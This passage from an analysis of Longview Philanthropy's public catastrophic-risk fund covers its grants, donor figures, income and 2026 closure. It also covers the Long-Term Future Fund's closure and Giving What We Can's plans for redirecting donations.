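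| 2024 | 10 | $1,293,000 | $2,200,000 |
| 2025 and 2026, before the final round | at least 6 | more than $1.3 million | more than $3.5 million |

The first three rows are sums of the individual grants that Giving What We Can and Longview announced. The last row is Longview's closing total minus the grants up to 2024.

That difference fits Longview Philanthropy's November 2025 announcement that it had made six grants that year from $1.5 million in donations. The announcement doesn't include the recipients' names or the grant amounts. If Longview granted the whole $1.5 million, the running total reached about $3.7 million, which is consistent with "more than $3.5 million". Neither figure suggests that the fund granted much more in 2026 before it closed.

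### Grants in late 2023 and 2024

Longview Philanthropy's announcement of the fund's 2024 report listed eight grants for 2023, three more than Giving What We Can had announced in August 2023. The three additional grants total $170,000 and were presumably covered in the December 2023 grants report, which is mentioned in a copy of the fund's old web page hosted by Granted AI, a grants directory.

| Year | Recipient | Work supported | Amount |
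|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FAR.AI | Finding weaknesses in AI systems that outperform humans | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Blueprint Biosecurity | Plans for far-UVC light, which kills airborne germs | $50,000 |
| 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | Protecting decisions about nuclear weapons from bias | $20,000 |
| 2024 | Six civil society organisations in the EU | Emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act | $733,000 |
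| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence | $210,000 |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Placing technical experts in government | $150,000 |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy | $150,000 |
| 2024 | Pacific Forum | Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts | $50,000 |

Longview put an asterisk beside some amounts to show that its other donors, or its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, had also helped fund the project. The marked amounts for 2023 seem to leave out this extra money. Three of them, for Harvard, METR and the Carnegie Endowment, match the sums in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 grants report* (2023), which covers only the Longtermism Fund. Longview marked only one 2024 grant, to the Pacific Forum. If other donors provided part of that $50,000, the total for 2024 is at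 most 4% too high.

Longview also briefly summarized what each 2023 grant had achieved. It reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative had "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention", a large claim for a $100,000 project built around a workshop. It reported a more modest result for the Carnegie Endowment, whose project had found that the risks of escalation to nuclear war were highly uncertain.

More of the fund's money went to work on AI over time. The European grants alone made up 57% of the 2024 total, and Longview described all six 2025 grants as at least partly work on AI. The 2025 grants covered AI policy in the United States and Europe, talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and research on what AI systems can do, including whether they could speed up the misuse of biology. Donors in 2022 gave to a fund for three kinds of risk. By 2025 it mostly supported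 work on AI, though some of that work also concerned the other two risks.

### Why Longview wanted many donors

The six European organisations had been invited to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the law's rules for general-purpose AI models. Longview paid them from this fund because the work was important and easy to explain, the need was urgent and the fund could pay quickly, and the organisations had to remain "credibly independent from any single interest group".

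Only the last reason depends on the number of donors. People may suspect that a policy group that depends on a grant from one billionaire, or from an AI company, speaks for its funder. The group can answer that suspicion more convincingly if part of its budget comes from a pool with 2,000 contributors.

An organisation with a grant from the fund could fairly say that no single donor was behind the money. This argument works best against the charge that industry is paying, and less well against the charge that one network of funders supports everybody on the same side of the debate. A sceptic could reply that a single grantmaker controlled the grants, since a few people at Longview chose the recipients and small donors had no say. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay Longview's running costs, and the pool may have depended heavily on a few large gifts.

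Longview treated a broad donor base as valuable but not essential. In the 2024 announcement, it wrote that support from many donors was "often" of particular value. A year later, it wrote that certain organisations "sometimes" benefit from such support, and that the fund's recipients were often, though not always, among them. Some of the grants could presumably have come from any funder.

### What the figure of 2,171 donors means

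According to Longview's November 2025 post, the $1.5 million came from 2,171 donors "in 2025". If that many people gave that year, they gave an average of about $690 each. But 2,171 may be the number of people who had ever given to the fund. In that case, the average for 2025 was higher, because not all of them gave that year. If half did, for example, they gave about $1,400 each.

The $1.5 million itself cannot be a lifetime total, since the fund had already granted $2.2 million by the end of 2024.

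The donor count is more likely to be cumulative. In the same post, Longview Philanthropy referred to the fund's "2,000+ individual donors" without mentioning a year, and in its closing notice it counted "more than 2,000" since the launch. Giving What We Can had also counted donors cumulatively when it ran the fund's communications.

The pace of growth also suggests that 2,171 is the cumulative number of donors by November 2025. Giving What We Can counted 598 donors in August 2023, after a year in which the fund had gained about 50 a month. Reaching 2,171 by November 2025 would have taken about 58 new donors a month, which is plausible given the earlier rate. Read literally, the figure means that 2,171 people gave in 2025, more than three and a half times as many as in the whole first year. The lifetime total would then be well above 2,171, because some earlier donors must have stopped giving.

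The closing notice is too vague to settle the question, because "more than 2,000" donors is true on both readings. If new donors had kept arriving at the same pace, even the cumulative count would have been near 2,700 by August 2026.

If the fund had roughly 2,171 donors over its lifetime and raised $3.5 million, each donor gave about $1,600 on average over its four years. If Longview's count left out people who gave through Giving What We Can's default fund, their $1.07 million must also be subtracted from the total, which lowers the average to about $1,100. Both averages are per person, so a monthly donor could reach either amount through many small gifts.

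### Growing income

The fund could grant only money it had received, so it must have taken in at least $1.4 million between August 2023 and the end of 2024. That is close to $90,000 a month, compared with $72,000 a month in the first eight months of 2023.

The $1.5 million for 2025 works out at about $140,000 a month if Longview counted from January until it published the post in mid-November. Much of the rise came from the default fund, which sent about $383,000 in July alone, in dollars and sterling combined. Without the default fund's transfers, the monthly figure would be about $85,000, so direct donations may not have grown. Either way, the published figures show no fall in income before the Longtermism Fund closed.

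### A small part of Longview's work

Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, to over 50 projects. The Emerging Challenges Fund's $1.5 million was at most 3% of that.

Most of Longview's money came from much larger donors. It invited anyone giving over $100,000 to contact its advisers, and offered them private funds for AI, nuclear weapons policy and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have feelings). According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, one of these funds raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Fifteen donors giving the $100,000 minimum would have matched everything the public fund received in 2025.

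The private funds also let Longview support confidential or riskier projects, because it sent their reports only to donors. Every grant from the public fund, by contrast, needed a justification that outsiders could read and accept. Longview steered its largest donors away from the public fund, which limited how large that fund could become.

Even the readers of Longview's appeal for its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, seemed more interested in the private ones. None of the post's six comments on the EA Forum discussed the Emerging Challenges Fund. The first endorsed the Frontier AI Fund and questioned the Digital Sentience Fund, and the other five continued the argument about digital sentience.

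### The closure

In that November 2025 post, Longview was still asking for donations and planned to spend them on organisations it would investigate in 2026. Less than a year later, it announced that the fund was closing.

Longview Philanthropy explained that a public fund covering several causes needs "sustained time and attention", and that its own strength is advising major donors. This is plausible given the figures. The public fund's grants required investigation, public reports and communication with some 2,000 people, and the same staff could direct many times as much money by working with a few wealthy donors. Longview continued some public fundraising through its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which covers only one cause and stayed open on Giving What We Can's platform.

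Longview stopped accepting new donations but agreed to include those already on their way if Giving What We Can received them by 30 September 2026. Giving What We Can was to contact people with recurring donations about what to do next.

All the remaining money goes into one last round of grants, which Longview planned for late 2026. The size of that round is not public. Giving What We Can's default fund sent the Longtermism Fund about $275,000 between December 2025 and June 2026, at the exchange rates used earlier, though Longview may have spent some of that before the final round. Longview promised a final grant report by the end of the year. On 21 November 2026 the fund's page still listed the report as planned, so the total of more than $3.5 million does not include the last grants.

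### The Long-Term Future Fund closes too

The Long-Term Future Fund, the other half of Giving What We Can's recommendation, announced its closure in August 2026 for different reasons. Its managers wanted to step back because they thought they could do more good in other work, some of it closely related to grantmaking. Their lead had also found that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

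EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team instead of handing the old fund's name to new managers, because the old fund's identity was so closely tied to the people who had run it.

By then the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about ten times what the Emerging Challenges Fund granted. Its grants averaged roughly $42,000, compared with about $125,000 for the Emerging Challenges Fund.

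EA Funds was adding staff to a public fund designed for donors of all sizes just as Longview was withdrawing from such funds, so the two closures do not amount to a general judgement against them. EA Funds argued that a great deal of philanthropic money from the AI industry was about to arrive and that the field had too few organisations ready to use it, which made small early grants valuable.

The new fund is still a poor substitute for the Emerging Challenges Fund. It favours early-stage projects, typically with grants below $150,000, and supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

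The outgoing managers planned to direct up to three-quarters of their remaining balance themselves, mostly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons. They planned to use the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds put this starting grant at about $1 million, which implies around $4 million was left.

### Giving What We Can's plans for the money

Giving What We Can now had a default fund for catastrophic risks but no open fund to recommend under it. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes two arrangements for donations, depending on when they arrive.

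Donations received before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds for their final rounds. Giving What We Can judged that both kept enough grantmaking capacity to spend the money well. It wanted new evaluations before allocating later donations. It would not extend its favourable view of the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has different staff and a somewhat different scope. Some of the pre-October donations could still reach the Transformative AI Fund through the share of the Long-Term Future Fund's balance set aside to start it.

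Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators for 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. It aimed to have the results of the evaluation by December. Even if they are favourable, it does not expect to send that fund the whole balance from the last quarter of 2026, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk.

The rest will wait for a larger set of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to take part in these with the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can expects to resume quarterly grants in the second quarter of 2027. If no evaluator meets its standard, its own researchers will probably choose recipients after consulting experts.

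The pause covers December, when many people make their largest donations, and money given then might not reach a recipient until the following spring. Giving What We Can argues that delaying is better than choosing with poor information. For donors who disagree, it lists three funds it has not yet evaluated and does not currently recommend: the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Founders Pledge fund for catastrophic risks.

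Longview referred its former donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund but noted that it had not evaluated that fund in depth. Some of their money may return to Longview if Giving What We Can decides to rely on Longview's nuclear fund.
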